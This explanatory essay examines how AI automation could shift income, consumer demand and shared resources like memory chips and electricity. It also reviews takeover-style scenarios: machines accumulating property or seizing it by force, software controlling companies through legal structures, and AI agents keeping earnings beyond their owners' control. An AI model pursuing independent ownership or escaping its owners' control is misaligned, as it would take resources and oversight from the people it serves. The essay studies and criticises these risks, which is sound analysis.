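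This argument and the island story both begin with people who already have all they want of what machines make. On the island there is nothing else to buy, so demand collapses. If the owners enjoyed singing, they could hire the workers to sing, and the workers could buy fish.

Forethought's essay nevertheless concludes that human services will probably slow the fall in the labor share without reversing it. One reason is that owners might spend their money on other scarce things instead, such as beaches, patented products or historical artifacts. They might also spend it on contests such as lawsuits, marketing and war, where having more than your opponent matters more than how much you have. Even people with every comfort might want to spend more on living longer or on philanthropy.

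Human services also take up the buyer's time. Even a free ticket to a mediocre play isn't worth using if there is something much better to do that evening. As machine-made entertainment improves, people may therefore want fewer human performances, however rich they are.

The essay's best argument is that AI might invent new things for machines to make faster than people tire of the old ones. Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over 50% of US soda sales in 1940 to under 20% today because companies kept inventing other drinks. If the only soft drinks had been Coke and 7Up, and only the supply of 7Up had grown, people would eventually have spent most of their soda money on Coke. Similarly, an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000, not foreseeing cars and smartphones, might have predicted that people would one day have enough horses, cheese and tents, and would spend almost everything on singers.

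Current spending gives the luxury argument little support. Arts, entertainment and recreation account for 1.1% of US output, and wages in that sector for less than 0.6%. Research by Joachim Hubmer, which the essay discusses, finds that richer Americans spend a larger share of their budgets on labor-intensive goods. But labor's share of income fell because firms kept finding new uses for machines. All this evidence comes from a time when people did most of the work that machines couldn't, so it can't show what buyers will pay for human company once machines can do everything else.

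A high labor share might not help most workers either. If the rich paid mainly for a few star performers, the typical worker would still have little to spend. Wages could also be high even if labor's share were low, because in an economy that had grown a hundredfold, a small share could still buy more than people have now.

### When automation no longer needs workers' savings

Workers affect production through their saving as well as their spending, because their savings help pay for new equipment. Automation might therefore reduce later production by cutting the wages people save from. Imas describes a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which this happens. People in the model work and save when young and live on their savings when old. Once software lasts longer, firms need fewer programmers to write it, so wages fall and young people save less. In one simulation, national income first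 rises by 7.8% and then drops to 4.2% below its starting point, because the stock of physical capital has shrunk by 65%. With a much higher saving rate, people end up permanently better off.

This is the reverse of the trouble on the island, where owners saved more than anybody could use. Here the economy saves too little.

*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) examines when automation can pay for itself. It distinguishes ordinary capital from "artificial labour", which does the work of people but can be owned and multiplied by investors like machines. Automation reaches *breakaway* when the savings from income on both cover the cost of maintaining the whole system and automating further.

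For example, suppose output is 100, of which ordinary capital earns 30, artificial labor 20 and human workers 50. Owners receive the income from capital and artificial labor and save 40% of it, which comes to 20. If keeping automation going costs 22, the other 2 must come from workers' savings. Now suppose firms automate more tasks, but so inefficiently that output falls to 98. Ordinary capital earns 29.4, and artificial and human labor earn 34.3 each. Owners' savings rise to about 25.5. If the cost of automation has risen to 24, it can now continue without workers' savings, even though the economy is less productive. Breakaway can therefore happen without better technology if enough income shifts to owners.

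After that, more artificial labor lowers workers' total income if firms can very easily substitute it for people, and raises their income otherwise. The number of jobs could also shrink while pay in the remaining ones held steady or rose.

Breakaway would remove one reason for investors to care whether workers prosper, but it would not mean that machines had stopped producing for people. In the example, owners still spend about 38 on themselves, and workers spend most of their 34. The model takes saving rates as given and leaves out what anyone wants to buy, so we can't use it to predict whether the growing stock of machines would make medicines, yachts or more machines.

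### Where the models disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what owners do with their extra income.

| Model | What owners do with extra income | What happens to production |
|---|---|---|
| Layoff model | Spend some of it in the same industry | The industry loses sales unless they spend enough |
| Imas | Save most of it once they have what they want | Output falls if firms can't invest the savings |
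| Saint-Paul | Spend it on a huge range of goods | Fewer goods for the mass market, more for owners |
| Forethought | Buy new inventions, scarce things and some human services | Machine-made goods keep most of the market |
| Edhan and Hellman | Save a fixed part of it | Automation can finance its own growth |

*Wealth Heterogeneity and Consumer Spending* (Beach, Gamber and Moran, 2025), a Federal Reserve staff note, estimates that households in the top fifth by income spend 0.8 cents more when they become a dollar wealthier, while other households spend 7.5 cents more. At these rates, a trillion-dollar increase in wealth would add about $8 billion to spending if it went to the top fifth, and $75 billion if it went to everyone else.

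The Federal Reserve's 0.8 cents is spending per dollar of wealth, so it isn't comparable with the 0.8 in the layoff model, which is spending per dollar of profit. If a dollar of shares earns five cents of profit a year, an owner who spends 0.8 cents is spending 16% of the profit. Beach and colleagues estimate that households spend about 65 cents of each dollar of income other than government benefits, but this is an average over all households and covers every kind of purchase. Owners probably spend less than that, and only part of it in any one industry, so the model's 80% threshold looks hard to reach.

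Low spending doesn't necessarily mean that the rich have everything they want. They may be saving for their children, building a company or trying to stay ahead of other rich people. People do get enough of particular goods. Imas cites the price of artificial light, which fell by a factor of 40,000 between 1800 and the 1990s without anyone wanting 40,000 times as much light. But the history of new products suggests that people keep finding more to want, at least while someone keeps inventing new products.

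What happens to the money that owners save is less clear. According to Beach and colleagues, US consumer spending between 2012 and 2019 was about 4.5% lower than earlier patterns of income and wealth would have predicted, and the growing concentration of wealth can explain nearly 90% of the gap. Their estimate rests on about thirty years of national totals, so other changes in the same period could explain part of the gap. The economy kept growing in those years, which suggests that a shift of money toward people who save more does not always shrink it. But the shift was small compared with a fall in labor's share of income to 5%.

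Even if owners invest everything they save, their goal may not be to sell more to consumers. Forethought's essay points out that rich people already compete by owning sports teams and rocket companies. People who would rather own more than consume more will also tend to hold a growing share of wealth, because they save more. In the extreme, two people competing to own the most capital could direct most production, if they kept control of it.

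Who would own the capital matters most for whose preferences count, but the models cover it least. If everyone owned an equal share of the machines, labor's share of income could fall to zero without making anyone's preferences count for less than anyone else's. Actual ownership is far from equal. The top fifth of US households by income own most corporate stock.

If all 110 people on Imas's island owned the machines equally and shared the income equally, and each wanted ten fish and ten coconuts a day, the same machines would supply 2,200 items a day instead of 200. Most of their capacity would still go unused, but only because everyone would have as much food as they wanted.

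## What happens when AI companies and households compete for the same resources?

Computer memory became about four and a half times as expensive in the year to autumn 2026, partly because AI companies ordered so much of it. Phones and laptops need the same memory, so many households paid more for them or went without. Data centers have also raised electricity bills in parts of the United States. These effects don't require income to move from workers to owners of capital, or AI agents to choose what people buy. The companies' spending is still derived demand, because their investors expect people or other firms to pay for AI services later. The idea that AI systems might become buyers in their own right is much more speculative.

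### How large is the build-out?

Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, calculates that US businesses' spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data center buildings equaled 2.5% of gross domestic product (GDP) in the third quarter of 2026, up from an average of 1.3% from 2009 to 2024. Some of this money buys ordinary office computers, so the increase of about 1.2 percentage points is a better measure of the AI boom than the total. Household consumption is much larger, at about 68% of GDP, but AI companies can still compete with households because they concentrate their spending on a few products.

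Six companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX) do much of the extra spending. Their combined investment reached an annual rate of $1 trillion, triple the rate at the start of 2025, although that includes spending on things like warehouses and rockets. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, expects AI investment in the United States to average 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. If companies complete the projects he counts, that would be a bigger boom, relative to the economy, than the railroads or the highways.

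Estimates of how much AI investment adds to economic growth differ widely. Goldman Sachs' chief economist, Jan Hatzius, said it contributed "basically zero" in 2025, while the Harvard economist Jason Furman attributed 92% of growth in the first half of that year to investment in information processing equipment and software, according to Gizmodo's *AI Added Basically Zero to US Economic Growth Last Year*. A major reason for the disagreement is that GDP includes only what a country produces, so statisticians subtract imports, and the United States imports most of its AI equipment. Knightley, in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, finds that technology investment made up 50% of growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026 on the broadest definition, and 36% on a narrower one that subtracts imports. He settles on about a third. Federal Reserve economists also estimate roughly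 a third for the first quarter, or 0.73 points out of 2.1, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026).

Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) shows that imports of AI equipment roughly canceled out AI investment in the third quarter, when the US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3%. That quarter may have been unusual. Коммерсантъ's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) links part of the surge in imports to a tariff that was due to start in December.

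The total before subtracting imports is more relevant to households that want a phone. A Korean memory chip in a Virginia data center adds nothing to US GDP, but phone makers can no longer use it.

### Memory chips

Nearly every phone, laptop and server needs a kind of working memory called DRAM. Two Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make about 70% of it, according to *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026). New factories take years to build, so in the meantime memory makers can supply AI companies with much more only by supplying other customers with less.

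TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year* reports that the contract price of one common memory chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. Worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, while the amount of memory sold rose only about 4%, so the average price was about 4.5 times as high. Over roughly the same period, shipments of phones and PCs fell by about 20%.

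Higher demand explains at least part of the rise in memory prices, because a drop in production alone would have reduced total sales, which instead rose slightly. Makers of phones and PCs sold fewer devices, so the additional demand must have come from elsewhere, and data centers are the obvious candidate. AI chips use a special fast kind of memory, but AI agents also do a lot of work on general-purpose servers, which use the same kind of memory as a laptop.

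AI companies probably don't deserve all the blame. Memory makers cut production in 2023 after heavy losses, which left them with little spare capacity. Another explanation for the drop in PC sales is that many people had already replaced their computers by late 2025, when Microsoft ended free support for Windows 10.

Retail prices have risen much less than memory prices because memory is only one part of a device. In South Korea, computers cost 23.7% more in August 2026 than a year earlier and tablets 22.5% more, according to 권's *반도체 호황 아래 소비자는 ‘칩플레이션’ 부담…컴퓨터 23.7%↑·태블릿 22.5%↑* (2026). US prices for computers and accessories rose at an annual rate of 25% in the three months to October, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Computer and Peripheral Prices Rise at a 25% Annualized Pace* (2026). That is about 6% over the three months.

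Buyers of cheap phones face the largest proportional price increase. Memory rose from 20% to 54% of the cost of a cheap phone's parts in a year, according to 황 (2026) in *메모리값 급등에 저가폰 부품원가 비중 54%⋯1년 새 2.7배 ↑*. If the parts used to cost $100 and the parts other than memory still cost $80, memory has gone from $20 to about $94, and the whole set now costs about $174. The maker of a luxury phone can absorb some of this by accepting a lower profit margin, but the maker of a cheap one has little margin to give up. Some small manufacturers are considering recycled memory. Gibson (2026) writes in *RAMageddon puts pressure on smartphone prices* that the shortage is affecting which models survive, so some people may find that the phone they would have bought is no longer made.

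Competition between AI companies and households for the same resources has both helped and hurt Samsung. The company made a record operating profit of about $80 billion in the third quarter, but its phone and network division lost money.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "quite terrible" that so much of the world's limited memory is in personal computers. After a backlash, he said people had taken the remark out of context. The argument behind it is reasonable, since a laptop's memory sits idle most of the day, while a data center can share the same chips among many users around the clock. A household could in principle get more from renting a chip than from owning one. But that helps only people who want what the data center offers, and a student who needs a laptop to write essays may not.

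High prices encourage supply. DRAM for servers cost about $1 per gigabit at the peak of the 2018 boom, and the general DRAM price later fell to between 20 and 30 cents before climbing to almost $2 in the current shortage. The figures aren't fully comparable, but they suggest that memory makers eventually produced enough after the last shortage. Klein reports that investment by suppliers is rising again, and the price of one common storage chip has stopped rising after 21 months. DRAM prices may take longer to level off. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports that the research firm TrendForce expected DRAM contract prices to rise another 10% to 15% in the fourth quarter, and suppliers expect shortages into 2028.

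### Electricity

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt AI data center running nonstop uses about as much electricity as 170,000 American households. The clearest evidence that this demand affects electricity bills comes from PJM, which runs the grid for Washington, D.C., and all or part of 13 states between New Jersey and Illinois.

PJM pays power plants to promise to be available when demand is highest. It sets the payment in an auction, accepting the cheapest offers until it has enough capacity, and then pays every plant the price of the last offer it needed. When demand is close to total supply, a small increase can therefore raise the payment to all the plants, including those built decades ago.

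PJM's independent market monitor estimated the effect of data centers by recalculating the auctions without them.

| Year (June to May) | Price per megawatt per day | Total cost | Cost due to data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | no estimate |
| 2025–26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion |
| 2026–27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion |
| 2027–28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion |

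Data centers account for about half of the cost over the last three auctions. The auction prices apply to most of the region. Prices reached a cap in the last two auctions, and the bill would have been higher without it.

Suppose a household uses 3 kilowatts when demand on the grid is highest. Its share of these payments is about $32 in the first year and $360 in 2026–27. If data centers account for 45% of the total in 2026–27, as the monitor's figures imply, they cost this household about $160 that year, or $13 a month. Actual bills depend on the state and the supplier. In New Jersey, typical bills rose 17% to 20% in June 2025, mostly because of the auction.

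The other half of the cost has different causes, such as the closure of old power plants and stricter rules about how much PJM can rely on gas plants in bad weather. The monitor's estimate also includes data centers that companies have planned but not built, so households may be paying for demand that never appears.

The effect is harder to find in national prices. US electricity prices rose 0.9% in October 2026, the most in six months, and EconoTimes links this to data centers. But fighting with Iran had also raised energy prices, so one month's figure is weak evidence of AI's effect.

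Large users can also make electricity cheaper for everyone else. Suppose a utility spends $600 million a year on power lines and plants and sells 6 billion kilowatt-hours, so it must charge 10 cents for each one to cover that cost. A data center then buys another 2 billion. If the existing equipment can handle it, the cost per kilowatt-hour falls to 7.5 cents. If the utility has to spend another $400 million a year and spreads the total evenly over all the electricity it sells, the cost rises to 12.5 cents. Existing customers gain as long as the new equipment costs less than $200 million a year.

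Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, a consulting firm, found in 2025 that average electricity prices, adjusted for inflation, tended to fall in the states where electricity use had grown most since 2019, as in North Dakota. But cheap electricity may attract data centers, and many utilities had spare capacity in those years. Van Nieuwerburgh expects companies to complete 183 gigawatts of AI data centers by 2032. At full load, these would use as much electricity as 156 million average households, which is more households than the United States has, and spare capacity can't cover that much demand.

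Regulators can protect households by making data centers pay for the equipment they need. Since 2025, new data centers in AEP Ohio's territory have had to pay for at least 85% of the electricity they say they will need, even if they use less. After the utility adopted the rule, connection requests fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Much of the demand was apparently speculative, and households would have shared the cost of preparing for it.

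### Are data centers crowding out homes?

US housing investment fell at an annual rate of 3.3% in the third quarter of 2026, while investment in computers and similar equipment grew at 37.4%. In *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, Rainey (2026) writes that data centers squeezed out home building. In *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, Wiseman (2026) blames high mortgage rates for the same drop.

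Both could be right if AI companies' borrowing pushes up interest rates. In *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, Baker (2026) says most analysts attribute the bulk of the past year's rise in long-term rates to AI spending, although he isn't sure he agrees. He thinks competition for workers matters more, and cites reports that businesses in several regions can't find construction workers. Deportations have also reduced the number of workers. The evidence here is much weaker than for memory, where we can compare prices and quantities directly.

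### Who pays in the end?

AI spending is derived demand because everyone in the chain expects to be paid by someone further along. A pension fund might lend money to a developer, who builds a data center and leases it to Microsoft. An AI company rents the computers and sells access to its model to a software firm. A supermarket pays the software firm to predict how much cottage cheese it will sell to households, which are the final buyers in the chain.

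If the household stops buying, the supermarket has less use for the software, which eventually affects the developer. But that can take years, and until then the developer acts on forecasts. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that long-term loans for data centers depend on uncertain demand for AI and on a few tenants.

So far, households pay directly for little of this investment. Data from two banks suggest that only 2% to 3% of American households pay for AI tools, typically $20 to $30 a month, according to Knightley. With about 130 million households, that is between $0.6 billion and $1.4 billion a year. The banks probably miss some subscriptions, such as those bought through app stores, but even ten times as much would be tiny compared with investment of $1 trillion. Investors are counting mostly on businesses, foreign customers, advertising, and growth.

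The longer investors wait for their returns, the more somebody has to pay them. An investor who wants 10% a year needs $110 next year for every $100 invested today, or $259 in ten years, or $673 in twenty.

The chain can also form a loop, because AI companies buy from each other. Suppose outside customers pay AI companies $20 billion a year, and each AI company spends 80 cents of every dollar it receives on services from the others. The first $20 billion leads to another $16 billion of sales, then $12.8 billion, and so on, for a total of $100 billion. If outside customers spend $5 billion less, total sales fall by $25 billion.

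If investors add $30 billion a year and the companies spend it in the same way, sales rise to $220 billion, although outside customers still pay only $20 billion. An industry like this can look healthy and bid memory chips away from phone makers while hardly anyone outside it buys what it produces. If the investors stop adding money, sales fall back to $100 billion.

Anthropic and OpenAI rent computing from other AI companies, but company accounts rarely report such sales separately, so the true share could be far from 80%. Sales to other AI companies are also not necessarily wasteful. A steel mill buys machines made of steel, which is useful because some of the steel it makes eventually goes into cars that people drive. Such trade would stop serving consumers if owners reinvested the proceeds forever, and self-financing automation would make that easier.

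### Can an AI system be a buyer?

Software can already make payments, and it can control assets such as a company's money if people let it, but it cannot legally own anything.

In May 2025 the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced *x402*, a protocol that lets software pay for things on the web. It is named after "402 Payment Required", a web error code that had gone almost unused since the 1990s. When a program requests data, such as a weather forecast, the server replies with the code, a price and a payment address. The program signs a payment from its digital wallet, usually in a currency tied to the dollar, and resends the request with the payment attached. The server checks the payment and delivers the forecast.

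A program can pay for a weather forecast without a bank account or card. It can use a wallet, which is essentially a secret key that lets any person or program holding it spend the money. The money normally still belongs to the person or company that put it there. If the program's user wants the forecast for a picnic, the program is a shopping agent. If a farm uses the program to decide when to cut hay, the payment is derived demand, because the farm wants the forecast to help it produce hay.

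US law allowed automated purchases long before AI agents existed. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which software can make a contract even if no person reviews it. The contract binds whoever uses the software.

Controlling a company would give software more independence. The law professor Shawn Bayern has described how someone could set up a limited liability company with themselves as the only member, write an operating agreement that requires the company to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw. The program would in effect control the company and the property it owns. Many states dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days, and legal scholars disagree about whether an operating agreement can prevent this. Wyoming has let software help manage certain companies since 2021, but those companies still have members.

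A more ordinary possibility is that human owners approve whatever their software suggests. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) think that agents able to carry out long tasks with little oversight may spread through the economy in the coming decade. Software could then direct a great deal of spending without owning any of the money.

Neither the United States nor the European Union treats an AI system as a legal person. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against doing so. In 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that an AI system can't be the author of a copyrighted work, partly because the author is the first owner of the copyright and machines can't own property. Legislatures could make AI systems legal persons that can own property, as they once did for companies.

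### An economy of machines

The economist Anton Korinek has asked what would happen if machines could own things. *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, from the Darden School of Business, describes his framework, which treats people and AI systems alike as entities that absorb resources, such as food or electricity, to maintain themselves and contribute work. The framework doesn't depend on whether a machine wants anything.

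Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, works this out in a model. In a simple version, output is

Y = √(T × L)

where T is land, which is fixed at 100, and L is the number of people and machines at work. Each person needs 1 unit of output to live, and the population grows or shrinks until everyone has just enough. Without machines, 100 people produce and consume 100 units.

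Now suppose a machine does as much work as a person but needs only 0.25 units of upkeep. If people own all the land, they do best with about 267 machines. Output doubles to 200, the machines' upkeep takes 67, and the remaining 133 can support 133 people. If machines own everything and use it all to multiply, there are 1,600 machines, output is 400, and no people are left.

The second economy produces twice as much as the first but serves no people. Korinek uses this result to reject the "fallacy" that an economy needs humans to provide demand. Even in the first economy, a person earns only 0.25 units from work, the same as a machine, and the other 0.75 from owning land, so people without land would starve.

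The numbers aren't a forecast, since modern populations don't grow until everyone is at subsistence. The model also doesn't explain how machines would come to own land. In a related talk, *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, Korinek (2018) suggests that machines might accumulate it through the market because they are more productive or more patient, or take it by force.

In the model, human wages and population eventually fall toward zero as machines improve, unless people keep all the property, AI systems have no use for the scarce resources that people need, or AI systems need something that only human labor can provide. Electricity and memory are early signs that people and machines use some of the same resources, though companies can make more of both.

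Korinek considers technology companies the closest thing to such entities today, because they use growing amounts of resources to improve themselves while their shareholders have little control. He pointed to the $20 billion they spent on server farms in 2018. The current spending rate of $1 trillion is as consistent with an ordinary investment boom as with his description. These companies still have human owners, who can sell their shares and spend the money.

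In *When AIs become consumers*, the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff (2025) presents a similar idea for a popular audience. He imagines technology companies selling energy, memory and processing power to trillions of AI agents, which earn cryptocurrency by working for other companies. Billionaires would no longer need ordinary people as workers or customers. Rushkoff thinks this could free everyone else to treat food and housing as shared resources, though he doubts that current technology will get that far.

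Agents can already pay for computing in roughly the way he describes. The rest is conjecture, and it has a gap. If an agent earns $10 for a task and spends $4 on electricity and memory, its owner will want the other $6. The agent's purchases are one of the owner's costs, like feed for a dairy cow, and the $6 goes to satisfy human wants or to buy more machines on a human's behalf. The agent could keep the $6 only if it had no owner, or if its owner had lost control of the wallet.

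## Does the market keep the economy serving people, and could AI end that?

An economy could stop serving most people even if AI systems never own anything. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and colleagues, 2025) argues that firms and governments have treated people fairly well partly because they needed them, and that AI could end that need. History gives some support to the first claim, but being needed has helped people mainly where they were also free to refuse. The second claim is a serious worry for people who live on wages, but much more speculative for those who own the AI systems.

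### The argument in six steps

Kulveit and colleagues suppose that AI improves gradually, without the sudden loss of control that warnings about AI usually involve, and that no AI systems plot together to seize power. In their scenario, machines become the better choice for one job after another. Their paper also covers culture and government, but the economic part goes roughly as follows.

1. The economy currently serves people fairly well.
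2. It does so partly because firms and governments depend on people as workers, customers and taxpayers.
3. Most people have money to spend only because somebody pays them to work.
4. AI will be able to do nearly all of this work better or more cheaply.
5. Competition punishes firms and countries that keep relying on people anyway.
6. Production can keep growing even if most people can't buy what it yields.

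If all six are true, an economy could grow for decades while serving people less and less, unless something replaced the old dependence.

The second premise describes *implicit alignment*, an institution's tendency to serve people because it depends on them, without being designed to. When a dairy raises wages to keep its packers, the packers benefit even though nobody set out to improve their lives. A minimum wage is not implicit alignment, because a legislature passes it to help workers.

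Kulveit and colleagues don't think that existing institutions are just or that they fully satisfy people's preferences. They call the outcome a substantial risk rather than predicting it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, Duvenaud said it is "definitely not a foregone conclusion" that people would lose their property.

### Was there much to lose?

Some critics reject the premise that the market keeps the economy serving people. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared the outcomes of 1,779 US policy questions from 1981 to 2002 with what different groups wanted, and found that the majority generally loses when it disagrees with economic elites or organized interests. Markets also give more weight to the welfare of people with higher incomes, and they sell many things that buyers regret. Duvenaud gives the example of clickbait, which gets more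 views than educational videos even though viewers wish they watched less of it and producers know it is worthless. If markets never served most people well, those people may not lose much if AI stops markets from serving them.

But even a small weight is worth having. In the earlier example, firms still made things for workers, even though workers had far less weight than owners. Firms would have stopped if the workers had earned nothing. People who own no capital therefore have the most to lose if wages disappear, however unfair the starting point.

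Doubts about the first premise can even make the argument more pessimistic. If voters already struggle to correct institutions that fail them, they may notice AI's effects late and do little about them.

### Did people do well because firms needed them?

The second premise can't be a general law. American cotton planters depended completely on enslaved workers, and the cotton economy did not serve those workers at all. The Black Death made labor scarce across much of Europe in the fourteenth century. Wages rose in England, despite a 1351 law meant to hold them down, but in much of eastern Europe landlords later tied peasants more tightly to the land. Workers benefited from being needed where they could leave for a better offer.

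Law, unions and votes therefore deserve much of the credit, but their effect is hard to separate from employers' dependence on workers. A strike works because the employer loses money while the workers stay at home. If a firm's machines keep running without them, a strike costs the firm little, even when the law protects strikers from dismissal.

Votes seem less tied to work. Retired people are the best example. Employers no longer need most of them, but the US government spends more on their pensions and health care than on its armed forces. Still, they paid into the system when they worked, and today's workers pay most of the taxes that support them, so we can't tell from their pensions what a country would do if hardly anyone worked.

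Duvenaud goes further and suggests that people got the vote because they were needed. On his account, free and educated citizens made countries richer and stronger, so competition between countries favored democracy. He points out that Western states have treated their citizens well for only the last two or three hundred years, roughly since industrialization began. The timing fits, but many other things changed in the same period. India fits the theory poorly, because it adopted universal suffrage when it was poor and mostly agricultural.

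Firms depend on customers for their money, whether it comes from a wage, a pension or a dividend. This half of the second premise would therefore still hold for anyone with an income, even if people no longer worked.

### Countries that live on oil

Governments that get most of their money from oil are the closest we have to governments funded by machines. The Intelligence Curse, a set of essays about AI and political incentives, uses them as a warning. A government that taxes wages gains when its people are healthy and well educated, but one that sells oil can pay its army and officials without depending on its people. Nusrat Molla, a researcher at Princeton's Andlinger Center for Energy and the Environment, adds that people who pay little tax have less reason to demand that their government account for its spending.

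This theory predicts that oil helps dictators stay in power. According to *The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014), it has done so since about 1980. The paper counts a country as an oil producer if it produces at least $100 worth of oil and gas per person a year. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries did so at more than twice the oil producers' rate, or five times their rate if the threshold is $500.

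The timing supports the explanation. Until the 1970s, foreign companies took most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Then governments nationalized the industry or renegotiated their contracts, and collected that money themselves. Oil began to hold back democracy at about the time it began to free rulers from depending on taxpayers.

Haber and Menaldo (2008) reached the opposite conclusion in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* They thought earlier research had compared countries that differed in too many ways besides oil, so they followed each country over time and found no sign that dependence on oil or minerals undermined democracy. In a later version, they classed 45 of 53 resource-rich countries as unharmed or helped, largely because most of these countries had become more democratic.

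Andersen and Ross reply that other countries had become more democratic too, and faster, so testing whether oil slows democratization requires comparing countries that have it with countries that don't. They also object that Haber and Menaldo's data start in 1800, when nobody was producing oil, so averaging over the whole period hides the recent effect. Both replies are convincing. Ross (2013) reviews the wider literature in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* and considers the evidence robust that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer.

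It is less clear that oil destroys democracies. The Intelligence Curse cites research by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway had been a stable democracy with honest officials for decades before it found oil. Its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen.

Living standards vary even among dictatorships. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom The Intelligence Curse quotes, compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Each country received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and in each, one ruler had held power since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept most of the money.

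The difference shows that a ruler who doesn't need people's work may still look after them. But Eibl and Hertog think rulers like Oman's built welfare states because they feared revolt. If so, these governments depended on their people for peace rather than taxes. The Intelligence Curse argues that AI surveillance and armed drones could end this kind of dependence too.

Oil states are a poor guide to the market side of the argument. They sell most of their oil to foreigners, many of whom burn it in their own cars, so human consumers still decide how much oil is worth pumping. The world economy as a whole has no outside buyers. Shops in Oman also stock what Omanis buy, whether their money comes from wages or from the state.

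### What competition does to firms

Many economists would question the fourth premise. Even if machines were better at everything, people could still do the work they were least bad at, and somebody would gain by hiring them at some wage. Duvenaud accepts this in principle but replies that the trouble of employing people could outweigh the value of their work, much as few firms would hire a twelve-year-old for a dollar an hour, even if it were legal. Wages could also fall below the cost of feeding a person.

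He illustrates the fifth premise with surgery. Once machines operate more safely than people, a hospital that insists on human surgeons risks its patients' lives, however much its managers like their staff.

People may lose influence before they lose their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, suggests that human workers will at first compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If these teams are more efficient but their human members have let the AI's values replace their own, important work could drift away from what people want while people are still nominally doing it.

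Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that slides toward disaster without serious opposition. In their account, feedback only makes things worse. But people who expect to lose their jobs may organize, strike or elect governments that restrict AI, possibly long before the technology is ready. Jedlička draws on the historian Alex Roland's view that technology creates options but people decide whether to take them.

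This is a fair criticism of any claim that the process is inevitable. The best reply is Duvenaud's point that people can see a disaster coming, as many did before the First World War, and still fail to coordinate to prevent it because each country fears what the others will do. Timing also matters, because strikes are powerful only while firms need the strikers.

The fifth premise also combines two kinds of competition. Firms competing for customers have to cut costs, so they may replace their workers, but they also have to please whoever is still buying. This competition moves production toward the owners' wants, as the earlier models of automation describe. Production that nobody wants would require a second kind, in which owners or countries compete over how fast they grow and anyone who stops to enjoy the proceeds falls behind.

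### Could the owners lose out too?

If people own all the AI systems, the profits go to people, who can spend them as they like. Markets would still follow human wants, though those of fewer people. This is the strongest objection to the idea that the economy could stop serving humans altogether.

Duvenaud answers with the example of the English aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and knew many of the entrepreneurs, yet most of the new wealth went to other people. English kings once had enormous power, but their successors are figureheads. He imagines future humans in the same position, nominally owning an economy hundreds of times larger than today's that they neither run nor understand. Others might eventually stop respecting their property rights. He admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for how people would lose even a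 small permanent income.

His examples of how it might start are fairly mundane. In August 2025, when Robert Wiblin recorded the interview, an ordinary saver who expected AI to succeed couldn't buy shares in Anthropic or xAI, because both companies were private. Large investors were able to invest first, though nobody had set out to exclude small savers.

*Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains in more detail how the owners of one era can fall behind in the next. The most valuable kind of capital may change, as it did from farmland to factories. Investing broadly doesn't solve this, because the fastest growth is often in new firms that no fund covers. Investors also can't claim all of a new business's profit, because they can't tell exactly how much it will earn. In addition, the people who run a firm know more about it than its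 shareholders do.

Even if newcomers take only 1% of the old owners' share in each round of investment, the old owners have half of the economy left after 69 rounds. If newcomers take half of that share each round, the old owners have less than 1% of the economy left after seven.

Readers of the essay disagreed about whether aristocratic families had kept their wealth. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another replied that people notice the families that kept their money and forget those that didn't, such as the French royals and the Qing dynasty. Neither gave figures for the typical aristocrat.

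The wealth the aristocrats lost, however much it was, went to industrialists and workers, who were also human. The same is true of the 1% in the calculation. If the newcomers are people, or AI systems that belong to people, wealth passes from some human owners to others. Humanity as a whole loses only if AI systems can keep what they earn. The essay assumes that some AI agents will be independent enough to keep their earnings, although it also finds little economic reason to build such agents.

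Duvenaud doubts that the law can keep denying AI systems property if they become the most productive and persuasive members of society. A person could also lend an AI system their name and bank account. But owners want the profits for themselves and would resist. *How to Count AIs* (2026) makes this point about companies that AI systems might run.

### Richer, with less say

People could lose most of their influence and still become richer, since even a small share of a vastly larger economy could exceed what they have now. The LessWrong essay predicts something like this, in which people live in great abundance but have almost no control over the future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts such an outcome as permanent disempowerment only if people also have no realistic way to regain their influence.

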